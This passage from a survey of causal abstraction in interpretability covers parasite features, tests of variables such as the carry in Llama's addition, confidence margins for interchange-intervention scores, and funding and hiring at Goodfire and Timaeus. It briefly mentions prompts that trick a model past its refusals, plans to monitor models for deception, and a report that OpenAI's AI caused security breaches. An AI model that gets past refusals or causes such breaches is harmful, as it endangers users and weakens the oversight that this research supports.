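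The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers used the task about Mary and John, with an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task, but the IIA with non-linear maps was 100 percent for all four sizes before any training. A model with random weights can't work out who received the drink, so the method must have come from the map. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

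The largest of the four models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored almost perfectly before, during and after this. The IIA for rotations rose with the model's accuracy, as it should if the method measures what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model stores the variable along a direction, but that they can't formally justify the inference. Rotations also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so part of their score may also come from the rotation rather than the model.

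Sutter and colleagues found one test that the complex maps failed. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training sentences, as it would be if the map worked like a lookup table. This fits Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply to the theorem, that an explanation should predict what happens with new inputs.

The 2025 paper recommends rotations or other linear maps when there is reason to think a variable lies along a direction. Otherwise, researchers must weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and the authors know of no principled way to do this. Researchers had the same argument about probes a few years earlier, because a powerful probe can memorise the property it is meant to detect. One remedy was to measure how much a probe could memorise and allow for it, and Aryaman Arora and others have applied this to causal abstraction.

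### A neuron for gender that seems to control verbs

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to be linear isn't enough to fix the problem, even though the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. Their example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so adding it doesn't change the model's outputs.

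Suppose the model also has a direction for grammatical number, and outputs "is" when the value along it is below zero and "are" when it is above. With the gender neuron's value first and the number direction's second, a sentence about a man might give (−1, −0.5), and one about a woman (1, −0.5). Both subjects are singular, so the model outputs "is" for both.

With the man as the base and the woman as the source, swap along the direction halfway between the two:

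- The source minus the base is (2, 0).
- Its component along the halfway direction is (1, 1).
- Adding this to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the model chooses "are".

Swapping the other way gives (0, −1.5), and the model outputs "is". The model appears to use the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, even though the gender neuron has no effect on anything.

A rotation can do this only for some values, because it reads the difference between two runs and writes the change along the same direction. If the value for grammatical number were −3 instead of −0.5, the first swap would give (0, −2) and the verb would stay singular. Other linear maps can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the change. Such a map could read the difference of 2 on the gender neuron and add 2 × (1, 2) to the base. The result would be (−1, −3) + (2, 4) = (1, 1), so the model would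 choose "are".

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs into two groups with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can create one whenever the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Suppose the groups are at least 2 apart, inputs in the same group differ by at most 0.2, and every input is 3 from the point where the verb changes. The map works as long as each unit of difference moves the activations by more than 1.5, so that swaps between the groups change the verb, and by less than 15, so that swaps within a group don't. The researchers also proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

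These theorems give a perfect match only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because the proof shows only that swaps within a group leave the output unchanged. Under the false rule about gender, a swap between two women should give a plural verb, but the verb stays singular. If researchers counted all four combinations of gender equally, the IIA would be 75 percent. Checking the network's answers on ordinary inputs first would expose this rule at once, but it would not help with a false account of a task that the network does well.

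The illusions that Makelov and colleagues found are one kind of parasite feature. Other kinds are harder to detect, because neither of their two directions has to be disconnected or dormant. A real model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are", without connecting the two. Removing the disconnected part would then leave the parasite feature intact. Wu and colleagues' defence of illusions also helps less here, because the two directions concern different things.

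### Agreement, addition and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than those in DAS to look for parasite features in real models. Each map rotates the activations, then applies a linear map to two of the resulting numbers. The researchers then swap one of those two.

They first taught the map the false rule about gender, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested it on 50 new pairs. They measured how much a swap multiplied the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts. In Pythia-1B the flexible map had a strong effect in many layers and did better than rotation. The best layers in two other models gave these results:

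| Model | Rotation only | Rotation and linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 times | 12 times |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 times | 17 times |

In GPT-2 Medium, rotation worked as well as the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason open, but one possibility is that ordinary DAS also finds parasite features there. They don't consider this case dangerous, because no researcher would propose that women take plural verbs.

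The carried 1 in addition is more worrying, because researchers have actually proposed it as a variable. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99 percent accuracy, but the 2025 benchmark found no convincing evidence that the model represents the carry. The flexible map seemed to find one. For example, swapping the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as it should.

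Sutter and colleagues made three checks in layer 20, where the map worked best:

- **Layout:** They moved activations to points all over the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. With a genuine variable, such as the number of a verb's subject, the two lined up, and each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form.
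- **Impossible carries:** They trained the map to find a carry worth some other amount than 10. If the carry were worth 3, the swap should change 91 to 88. This worked for every amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 percent.
- **Removal:** They deleted the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average.

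The impossible carries are the strongest evidence, since no sensible way of adding has a carry worth 3. The removal test is weaker because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The conclusion also fits Feucht and colleagues' evidence that Llama adds with repeating waves. But Llama could represent a carry in a non-linear way that these maps can't find.

In a third task, Llama classified sentences such as "The concert was superb and rewarding" as positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make it depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and swaps using that map multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37.

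These results show that testing on new inputs exposes lookup tables but not parasite features, which carry over to new inputs because the two directions are really in the model. The words in the sentiment test had not appeared in the map's training, and Makelov and colleagues had also tested their directions on new names and sentence patterns. Restricting maps to rotations rules out lookup tables and many parasite features, but such maps miss any variable that the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to keep using flexible maps for hard tasks, provided they check for parasites. Searching for an impossible variable is a useful control, because a method that can find a carry worth 3 provides little evidence when it finds one worth 10.

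### Several explanations for one network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and others showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Researchers call this non-identifiability. Makelov's three-number network is a small example of the second problem, because x seems to be stored both in h₃ and along the halfway direction.

The two algorithms that fitted Alpaca were compatible, so the non-identifiability there was harmless. It becomes a problem when the explanations conflict, as when the same adder seems to store both x + y and y + z. Parasite features can add to the problem by giving researchers more false algorithms that fit.

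Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a successful alignment doesn't guarantee that a model implements the proposed algorithm. They ask an easier question, which is whether two models work in the same way, whatever that way is. Their test has four steps:

1. Make variants of each model by altering parts that have no effect on the task.
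2. Check whether the first model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the second model.
3. Do the same for the second model.
4. Repeat many times. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

They tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia use different mechanisms for the task about Mary and John. The scores on that task were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

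A researcher could therefore study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one that works in the same way. But the test can't establish that the explanation of the small model is right. The test also depends on knowing which parts of a model have no effect on the task.

### Where the critics work

The 2025 theorem came from ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology. Denis Sutter led the work as a graduate student, with financial support from Sutter's parents. The 2026 paper added three researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. Alan Sun is at Carnegie Mellon University and Mariya Toneva is at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange listed their affiliation as SERI MATS, an AI safety research training programme that later supported Julian Minder, the 2025 paper's second author.

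The papers don't list departments or degrees, so they don't show whether any of these critics is formally trained. The critics' other publications are mostly in computational linguistics and machine learning. Tiago Pimentel, the last author of both papers led by Sutter, took part in the earlier argument about probes. Sasha Boguraev and Kyle Mahowald, two of the Texas authors, had worked with Christopher Potts to study English sentence structure using DAS, the tool they later criticised.

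The people who built the theory also helped with the criticism. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply to Makelov and colleagues and the version of their paper that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. He and Potts gave comments on the 2025 theorem, and he discussed parasite features with the team that described them.

The mathematics in these objections is not specialised. The 2025 proof depends on the fact that a line has more points than there are whole numbers, which students of logic and mathematics learn early, and the 2026 proofs use linear algebra. Researchers who knew the tools well could find the weaknesses without a background in philosophy or causal inference. People with that background have contributed more to explaining what the weaknesses mean. Geiger wrote the main philosophical answer to the 2025 theorem with Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard. Sebastian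 Weichwald, a lead author of the 2017 paper on exact transformation, published an analysis with two colleagues in 2025 that makes the point, also found in the reply to Makelov, that whether a swap counts as an illusion depends partly on which definition of causality one uses.

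## Causal-inference groups working on abstraction

Weichwald is among the causal-inference researchers who study abstraction, many of whom apply it to systems other than neural networks. Some of them met in Rio de Janeiro on 25 July 2025 for a workshop on Causal Abstractions and Representations, held at the end of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). UAI's *Workshops* (2025) lists the organisers as Yorgos Felekis of Warwick, Riccardo Massidda of Pisa, Urmi Ninad of the Technical University of Berlin, Adèle Ribeiro of Münster and Fabio Massimo Zennaro of Bergen.

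Massidda (2025), a call for papers, covered causal abstraction, causal representation learning (finding causal variables in raw data such as images), causal graphs whose nodes are groups of variables, and systems that behave differently at different scales. It also covered benchmarks and criticism of how usable the theory is. The listed topics did not include neural network interpretability. At the workshop, researchers presented posters and a few talks alongside Beckers's keynote. There were no formal proceedings, so the workshop's size is hard to judge.

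None of the three workshops that UAI's *Workshops* (2026) lists for the following year is on abstraction. But the University of Hamburg's Institute of Philosophy scheduled a two-day meeting on abstraction for June 2026, with speakers from Bern, Glasgow, New York, Paris and elsewhere, according to PhilEvents' *Workshop: Causal Models, Causal Abstraction, and Levels of Causation*.

### When merging values loses something that matters

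Anyone with a neural network's files can compute what an intervention on it would do, but nutritionists and economists have no such files for the systems they study. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2023) point out that existing definitions let a researcher check whether one given model abstracts another, but in practice neither model is available and the researcher has only limited data about the detailed system.

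One of their examples is a study of restaurant meals and body weight. The data record the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in each dish, and a food scientist replaces all three with calories:

calories = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

A dish with 50 grams of carbohydrate and one with 50 grams of protein then have the same value, 200. This is safe only if the two dishes have the same effect on weight. Xia and Bareinboim call this requirement the abstract invariance condition. If τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, the condition is that

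whenever τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), also τ(F(v₁, u)) = τ(F(v₂, u))

for all outside influences u, where F recalculates every variable once by its own rule. In words, two low-level states can share a high-level description only if their immediate effects share one too.

Total cholesterol fails this test because its two components have opposite effects on the heart. The test is hard to apply because it requires knowledge of mechanisms that nobody has. Researchers who compress images or other large datasets usually discard information without checking whether it had any effects.

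Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, worked out what to do when the condition fails. Their example has two insurance companies that sell three plans:

| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of first company's customers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of second company's customers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

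Suppose an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive and asks how often claims would succeed if everyone had a cheap plan. The answer could be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cheap plan people get, so no high-level model can be right under the older definitions.

A projected abstraction answers the question in four steps:

1. Keep the high-level variable, with its two values.
2. Put the lost detail, which of the cheap plans a customer has, into a hidden variable that counts as an outside influence.
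3. Give the hidden variable the probabilities that the plans already have. Among the first company's cheap plans, these are 0.8 for plan 1 and 0.2 for plan 2. At the second company they are the other way round.
4. Calculate the effect. For the first company it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and for the second it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Setting the plan to cheap now means giving each customer a cheap plan at random, in the proportions in which their company sells those plans. Xia and Bareinboim proved that, under this definition, the high-level model they construct matches the detailed one on every question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals.

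The high-level model needs a more complicated causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan, so once the plan is fixed, the company makes no difference. In the high-level model, the company does make a difference (0.74 versus 0.26), because it is a clue to which cheap plan a customer has. The graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to claim. In general, when a variable has lost relevant detail, its causes get arrows to its effects, and its effects may need a hidden common cause. Xia and Bareinboim proved that the enlarged graph captures all the constraints on the high-level variables. Researchers can then apply standard methods to this graph to find out whether the available data can answer a causal question.

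They tested the extra arrows with coloured images of handwritten digits, reducing each image to whether its colour was light or dark. A model that used the old graph never learned the right answer, however many examples it had. A model that used the enlarged graph kept improving as it got more examples, and its error was lower than that of a model that worked on the full images.

In a second test, digit and colour were correlated in the data, so 0s were usually red and 5s were usually cyan. A model asked for images in which someone had set the digit to 0 should produce 0s of every colour. If asked what an image of a cyan 5 would have looked like as a 0, it should produce a cyan 0. The pair's earlier method could do both reasonably well if it summarised each image in 16 numbers, but not if it had to use a single bit. The new method could do both with one bit because the model filled in the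 lost detail by sampling.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had already averaged an abstraction's error using the probabilities of different low-level interventions. Xia and Bareinboim use such probabilities to define the high-level effect, so the effect can change when the probabilities do. If the first company sold more of plan 2, for example, the figure of 0.74 would fall even though neither plan had changed.

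Both researchers work in Columbia University's CausalAI Lab. Elias Bareinboim earned a doctorate under Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to UAI's *Keynote Speakers* (2025), and so almost certainly counts as formally trained. Bareinboim wrote a 2022 chapter on Pearl's causal hierarchy with Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, which links the lab to the Stanford logicians.

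### Learning the translation from data

Sometimes researchers have two causal models of the same system but don't know how to translate between them. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) imagine two laboratories that study lung cancer, one recording smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, and the other only smoking and cancer. The laboratories agree on which variables correspond, but not on which values do.

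Suppose the first laboratory classes people as non-smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers, with cancer rates of 2, 10 and 10 percent under the corresponding interventions. The second uses only "no" and "yes", with rates of 2 and 10 percent. If light smoking translates as "yes", the two models give the same rate for every intervention. If it translates as "no", the first model gives 10 percent for light smoking and the second gives 2. The method searches for the translation that minimizes the largest such difference.

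Trying every translation soon becomes impossible. There are 5,103,000 ways to map ten low-level values onto five high-level ones if each high-level value must be used, and three such variables together have more than 100 billion billion. Zennaro and colleagues therefore turned the search into one that a computer can do by gradual adjustment, as in training a neural network:

1. Give every pairing of a low-level value with a high-level value an adjustable weight, w.
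2. Turn the weights for each low-level value into shares that add up to 1. The share for a pairing is e^(w/T) divided by the sum of these terms over all the high-level values.
3. Measure the disagreement between the two models under the resulting blurred translation, and add a penalty if some high-level value has nothing mapped to it.
4. Adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the total, and repeat.

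The lower the number T, the closer the translation is to a definite choice. Weights of 0.7 and −0.2 give shares of 0.71 and 0.29 when T is 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 when T is 0.2. In larger models, the same variable appears in many comparisons, and a translation that works for one may make another worse, so the method adjusts all the translations together.

The application was manufacturing batteries for electric cars. Engineers want to predict how much material a given set of conditions will deposit when they coat the electrodes, but experiments are expensive, so each laboratory has little data. Zennaro (2024) explains in *Structural Causal Models, Abstraction, and Learning* that a French group had recorded a few statistics at several stages of manufacture, while a British group had measured the coating stage in detail across space and time. Zennaro and colleagues learned a translation from the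 British model to the French one, converted the British data, and used the combined data to predict results for conditions outside the original sample. They report that combining the data was beneficial, and describe the work as the first real-world use of a method for learning abstractions between causal models.

A translation learned from one set of conditions can fail in another. For example, a broken thermostat can look like a working one until the weather turns cold. Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations avoid this problem because they must hold under every possible distribution of outside influences, but researchers can't collect data under all of them.

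Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, take a middle course. They estimate the distribution of outside influences from the data, then consider every distribution within a chosen distance, ε, of that estimate. The method picks the translation whose error is smallest under the worst of these:

min over τ of max over nearby distributions of the average error

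If ε is zero, this reduces to the earlier methods, which rely entirely on the data. A larger ε might include some cool days, which would reveal that the thermostat is broken. In experiments, the robust translations did better than existing ones when conditions shifted and when the researchers had misdescribed the models or the correspondence between interventions. The method assumes that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the translation is linear.

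### Papers that cross into interpretability

Massidda has the most direct link with the Stanford group. In 2023 Massidda, Atticus Geiger, Icard and Davide Bacciu published a paper on abstraction with soft interventions. Massidda and Bacciu then wrote *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) with Sara Magliacane, who works at Saarland University and the University of Amsterdam.

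Magliacane worked with Geiger and Pîslar on *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). They combine an algorithm that describes a network only on some inputs with other algorithms, so that different inputs can use different intermediate variables, or none. For example, in the adder whose group of neurons L can't hold a sum above 17, the algorithm that stores x + y fails on the ten inputs where x and y are both 9. A combined model could use that algorithm for the other 990 inputs and leave these ten without an intermediate variable.

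A combined model could match the network perfectly yet explain nothing if it used no internal structure for any input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger therefore report both the model's accuracy and the number of inputs it explains with some internal structure.

David Reber studies language models at the University of Chicago, advised by Victor Veitch. Reber's university profile describes the research as interpretability from the perspective of causal inference, particularly what it means to locate a human concept in a model and how to check such a claim. Reber hopes to use this work to monitor models for deception and long-term planning. Reber will count as formally trained if the thesis is on causal inference.

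### A biostatistician's margins of error

Amir Asiaee, of the biostatistics department at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, applied statistics to the intervention tests themselves in July 2026. Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, but often report it without a margin of error. For n randomly chosen swaps, a standard margin is

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the chance of being wrong that one is prepared to accept. With 1,000 swaps and a 5 percent chance, the margin is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 could be anything from about 0.86 to 0.94.

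This formula works only if people choose the number of swaps in advance. In practice they check the score after 100 swaps, again after 500, and stop when it seems good enough, which makes them more likely to be misled by a chance result. Asiaee uses margins that remain valid however often people check. The simplest version divides the 5 percent among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to 0.095.

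A second version is much tighter when the results vary little. It tests a value such as 0.85 with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets before each swap that the true IIA is different. If the true IIA is 0.85, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So if the gambler does reach 20 dollars, one can rule out 0.85. Repeating this for every possible value leaves a range that contains the true IIA, with at most a 5 percent risk of error.

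Asiaee tried both versions on a small network that reads handwritten digits, compressing a layer of 512 neurons in several ways and testing whether the smaller network still matched the original under swaps. Some results for 256 neurons were:

| How the layer was reduced | IIA, each neuron swapped with probability 0.5 | IIA, with probability 0.1 | Swaps needed to confirm 0.90 at probability 0.1: simple version | Betting version |
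|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the neurons that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging neurons with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeping neurons at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

The savings matter for large models, where every swap takes time. In the table, even a random half of the neurons scores above 0.95 when the swaps are gentle, so a high IIA means little unless researchers also report how severe the swaps were and what a random choice of neurons would have scored.

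On the task about Mary and John, Asiaee ran GPT-2 Small on a corrupted sentence and replaced the activations of selected components with those from a normal run. Replacing thirteen components restored about 97 percent of the preference for the right name, and replacing three restored about 96 percent. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.005 with the betting version and about 0.070 with the simple version.

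Asiaee distinguishes estimation, which is how precisely one knows a score, from identification, which is whether the score reflects the causal structure of interest. The method deals only with estimation, so it doesn't help if the variable is wrong to begin with. A parasite feature that passed nearly every swap would also get an excellent certificate.

### What the evidence can support

Identification is the subject of a paper by six researchers in Montréal, Boston, Cold Spring Harbor and Tübingen. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about language models by the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

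- **Observation:** a probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that one can read refusal from that layer, but not that the layer produces it.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations makes the model refuse more often. This shows an effect under the conditions tested. The same change may not work against a new trick for getting round the refusal.
- **Counterfactual:** a particular prompt tricked the model, and a particular change to the activations would have made it refuse. This is a claim about that one run, and extending it to other prompts needs a model of the mechanism.

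They argue that researchers often draw conclusions at a higher level than their evidence supports. For example, removing a circuit (a small set of connected components) may change the model's behaviour on the test prompts. This is evidence about an intervention, but researchers may present it as proof that this particular circuit is responsible.

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled data. Networks are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change, but nobody can both give a patient a pill and withhold it. It is harder to know what the changed activations represent. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about sport and every gloomy one is about politics, analyzing those texts can't show whether a direction represents mood or topic. Causal representation learning has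 theorems about what variation the data must contain for a method to separate such concepts, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use them.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions. None of the first ten papers had a section on them, and neither did any of the 30 in a second check, where two people classified each paper. Many papers instead offered a good score on some test as support for a causal claim. The finding that no paper had such a section is more reliable than any of the percentages, because Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and some of their detailed counts depended on the classification rules.

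### Why the crossing is still small

So far the two communities overlap more in the papers they write than in the jobs they hold. Reber's main research is interpretability, but Massidda, Magliacane and Asiaee have written about neural networks alongside other work. ML Anthology's *CLeaR 2025* lists 58 papers at that year's conference on causal learning and reasoning, including the paper on combining causal models and one by Willem Schooltink and Zennaro that connects two general ways of defining abstraction.

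One obstacle is that the two groups lack different things. Much of Xia and Bareinboim's mathematics is for working out what a researcher can infer about an intervention without performing it, but someone studying a neural network can simply perform it. That person usually lacks the right high-level variable, whereas the battery researchers had agreed on their variables before they began.

These researchers also differ in how they treat probability. Geiger and colleagues left it out of their general theory, whereas Zennaro, Felekis, Xia and Bareinboim all define a successful abstraction by comparing probability distributions. Results therefore don't carry over between the two approaches without some translation. Asiaee's work suggests one way to connect them, since a test of a deterministic network still depends on which inputs and swaps the researcher draws.

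The theory also has many other uses. Felekis and colleagues mention climate models and simulations of many interacting agents, and Zennaro, in a 2024 talk, lists explaining AI systems as one of three applications. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026), in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, apply abstraction to groups of agents that act strategically. They prove that simplifying a causal model and then deriving the agents' strategic situation from it gives the same result as doing the steps in reverse.

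Funding partly follows these uses. The battery paper's affiliations include the Faraday Institution, a British centre for battery research, and Xia and Bareinboim thank American science, defence and energy agencies, along with Amazon and JP Morgan. But the National Institute of Mental Health and an institute that funds research on patients' treatment partly funded Asiaee's work on neural networks.

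## Who pays for the work and what they hire for

The Stanford group that applied causal abstraction to neural networks has partly moved out of the university. Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard now work at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Zhengxuan Wu works at Google DeepMind. A charitable funder paid for the first step of this move, and investors and a large AI laboratory pay for the rest.

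### Geiger's non-profit group

In October 2023, two months before finishing a doctorate at Stanford, Geiger started the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R Group. In an April 2024 CV, Geiger describes it as a remote non-profit whose research is grounded in theories of causality and abstraction. The group also offered remote internships to students in other countries, who didn't need a place at Stanford to take part.

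The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Geiger's CV dates the grant that started the group to 2023–2025. In September 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended what appears to be a second grant, of $737,000 over two years, for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme. The funder classes this grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so it was paying for a theory of causal models in the hope of making AI safer.

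The grant comes to $368,500 a year. Goodfire advertises up to $400,000 a year for a single research scientist.

Geiger's papers from this period have authors at several institutions, so it is hard to say exactly what the money produced. The main theoretical result was the 64-page paper in which Geiger and colleagues set out the general theory, which names the group alongside Stanford. ML Anthology lists 20 publications by Geiger, some of them from before the group existed. The recent ones include the studies of how language models track beliefs and retrieve facts from a text, and *AxBench* (2025), which Wu led. *AxBench* found that simple methods of steering a language model work better than sparse autoencoders. Geiger's CV doesn't name the interns or their subjects, so it doesn't show whether the mentorship programme brought in people from philosophy or logic.

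The group may have closed, or it may continue in some form alongside Geiger's work at Goodfire. In January 2026 Geiger's own page still listed the group as Geiger's current post, although Geiger had lectured for Goodfire the previous autumn. A two-year grant from September 2024 would have run out around September 2026.

### Goodfire

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Researchers who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI and Google DeepMind founded it in San Francisco. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024 and estimates that the company had about 39 employees in early 2026.

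Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and another in February 2026. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of notes on a podcast with two of its staff, puts the later round at $150 million and the company's value at $1.25 billion. That round was about 200 times the size of Geiger's two-year grant. Goodfire's *Research Scientist* job advert, online in November 2026, puts the total raised at more than $200 million. Anthropic is among the investors.

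The company has to earn money from interpretability as well as study it. Its early customers included the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and the Japanese company Rakuten, and in 2025 it announced partnerships in genomic medicine and materials science. It now says it builds agents and infrastructure to understand, monitor and align AI models.

Demand from the large laboratories grew quickly in 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The acquisition price being considered was more than four times Goodfire's value in February. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that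 will independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, where Wu has been a research fellow. A company has an obvious conflict of interest if it assesses a firm that has considered buying it, and OpenAI's protocols include a section on disclosing conflicts.

Goodfire employs Geiger, who teaches the theory of causal abstraction as well as using it, but the company hasn't published when Geiger joined. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* (2025) presents three lectures that its researchers gave in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford in autumn 2025, including one by Geiger. Geiger's lecture began with about ten minutes on steering models by changing their activations, then eleven on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given component.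 The rest covered causal abstraction, including interchange interventions, distributed alignment search (DAS) and the work on beliefs.

In another of the lectures, Ekdeep Singh Lubana asked what counts as an explanation of how a language model works, a question philosophers of science would recognise, and argued that different answers lead to different levels of analysis. Goodfire was also helping to organise a new Stanford course on interpretability.

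Icard is spending the 2026–27 academic year at Goodfire, working full-time on the science of interpretability. This is the clearest case of an interpretability company employing a logician. But the arrangement lasts one year, and Icard is an established professor who had already written many papers with Geiger, so it is weaker evidence that the company would hire a new graduate in logic.

After completing a doctorate in computer science in 2026, Wu joined Google DeepMind, a much larger employer, to work on interpretability. Wu had also worked as a software engineer for several years, and could have applied for most interpretability jobs without knowing causal abstraction.

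### What the adverts ask for

Goodfire's advert for a research scientist exists in two versions. Goodfire published the earlier one when it had raised only $57 million, and the requirements hardly changed as the company grew. Applicants need:

- a doctorate, or equivalent experience, in machine learning, computer science or a quantitative science
- deep familiarity with large models
- fluency in Python and in machine-learning software such as PyTorch
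- strong writing and communication skills
- the drive to move quickly and take ownership of their work

Familiarity with interpretability is preferred but not required. The advert doesn't mention causal abstraction, logic, philosophy or proving theorems. The most closely related area of work it lists is "interpretability mechanisms", described as foundational research on how models represent and process information. Someone in that area could work on causal abstraction, but could equally spend all their time on experiments. The job also includes building prototypes and helping engineers turn research into products.

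Geiger would meet most of these requirements. Linguistics is not one of the subjects listed, but Geiger also has a master's degree in computer science, and Geiger's 2024 CV lists Python and PyTorch as skills. As a student, Geiger spent a summer building a cloud system to process satellite data. A logician without comparable programming experience would find it much harder to qualify, although "equivalent experience" leaves some room. Adverts are also an incomplete guide to hiring, because a company can approach people whose work it already knows.

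Goodfire announced a fellowship in October 2025. The listing, *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*, which has an AI-written summary, describes a paid project of one or two months for researchers or engineers early in their careers. Fellows get free computing, a mentor from the technical staff and a chance to write a research post with them. They may work remotely. Goodfire strongly prefers people who could move into a full-time job afterwards.

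Goodfire's fellowship is too short to teach a philosopher to run experiments on large models. It would better suit someone who can already program and wants to show what they can do in interpretability. For example, a philosophy student who had replicated a study that used DAS might have a reasonable chance of being accepted. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship gave philosophers about eight months, but it covered AI safety in general.

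Timaeus, a research organisation of about 20 people, advertises separately for theorists. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects the geometry of a network's possible weights with how the network learns. Causal abstraction tests what a network's activations do, whereas Timaeus looks for structure in the weights. In spring 2026 Timaeus wanted three research scientists, and described three kinds of person who might fit:

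| Profile | Training | Programming | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentalist | Graduate degree or equivalent experience | Strong skills in PyTorch and in training across many machines | Enough to follow the research |
| Theorist | Graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, preferably a doctorate | Useful but not required | Proving theorems and connecting them to predictions that experiments can test |
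| Computational statistician | Strong background in computational statistics | Comfortable running experiments in PyTorch | Deep knowledge of methods for sampling from complicated distributions |

Timaeus does not expect applicants to know singular learning theory in depth. It gives algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and statistical physics as examples of what its existing staff studied. Logic isn't among them, although a logician with a degree in mathematics or theoretical computer science would meet the advert's stated requirements. Timaeus also values experience with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and some logicians have that experience.

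The theorist's job is therefore open to people who probably wouldn't meet the requirements in Goodfire's advert. It also pays less, as Timaeus offered $80,000 to $200,000 depending on seniority and location, while Goodfire offers $200,000 to $400,000. Timaeus's funders include Coefficient Giving, which also supported Geiger's group, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

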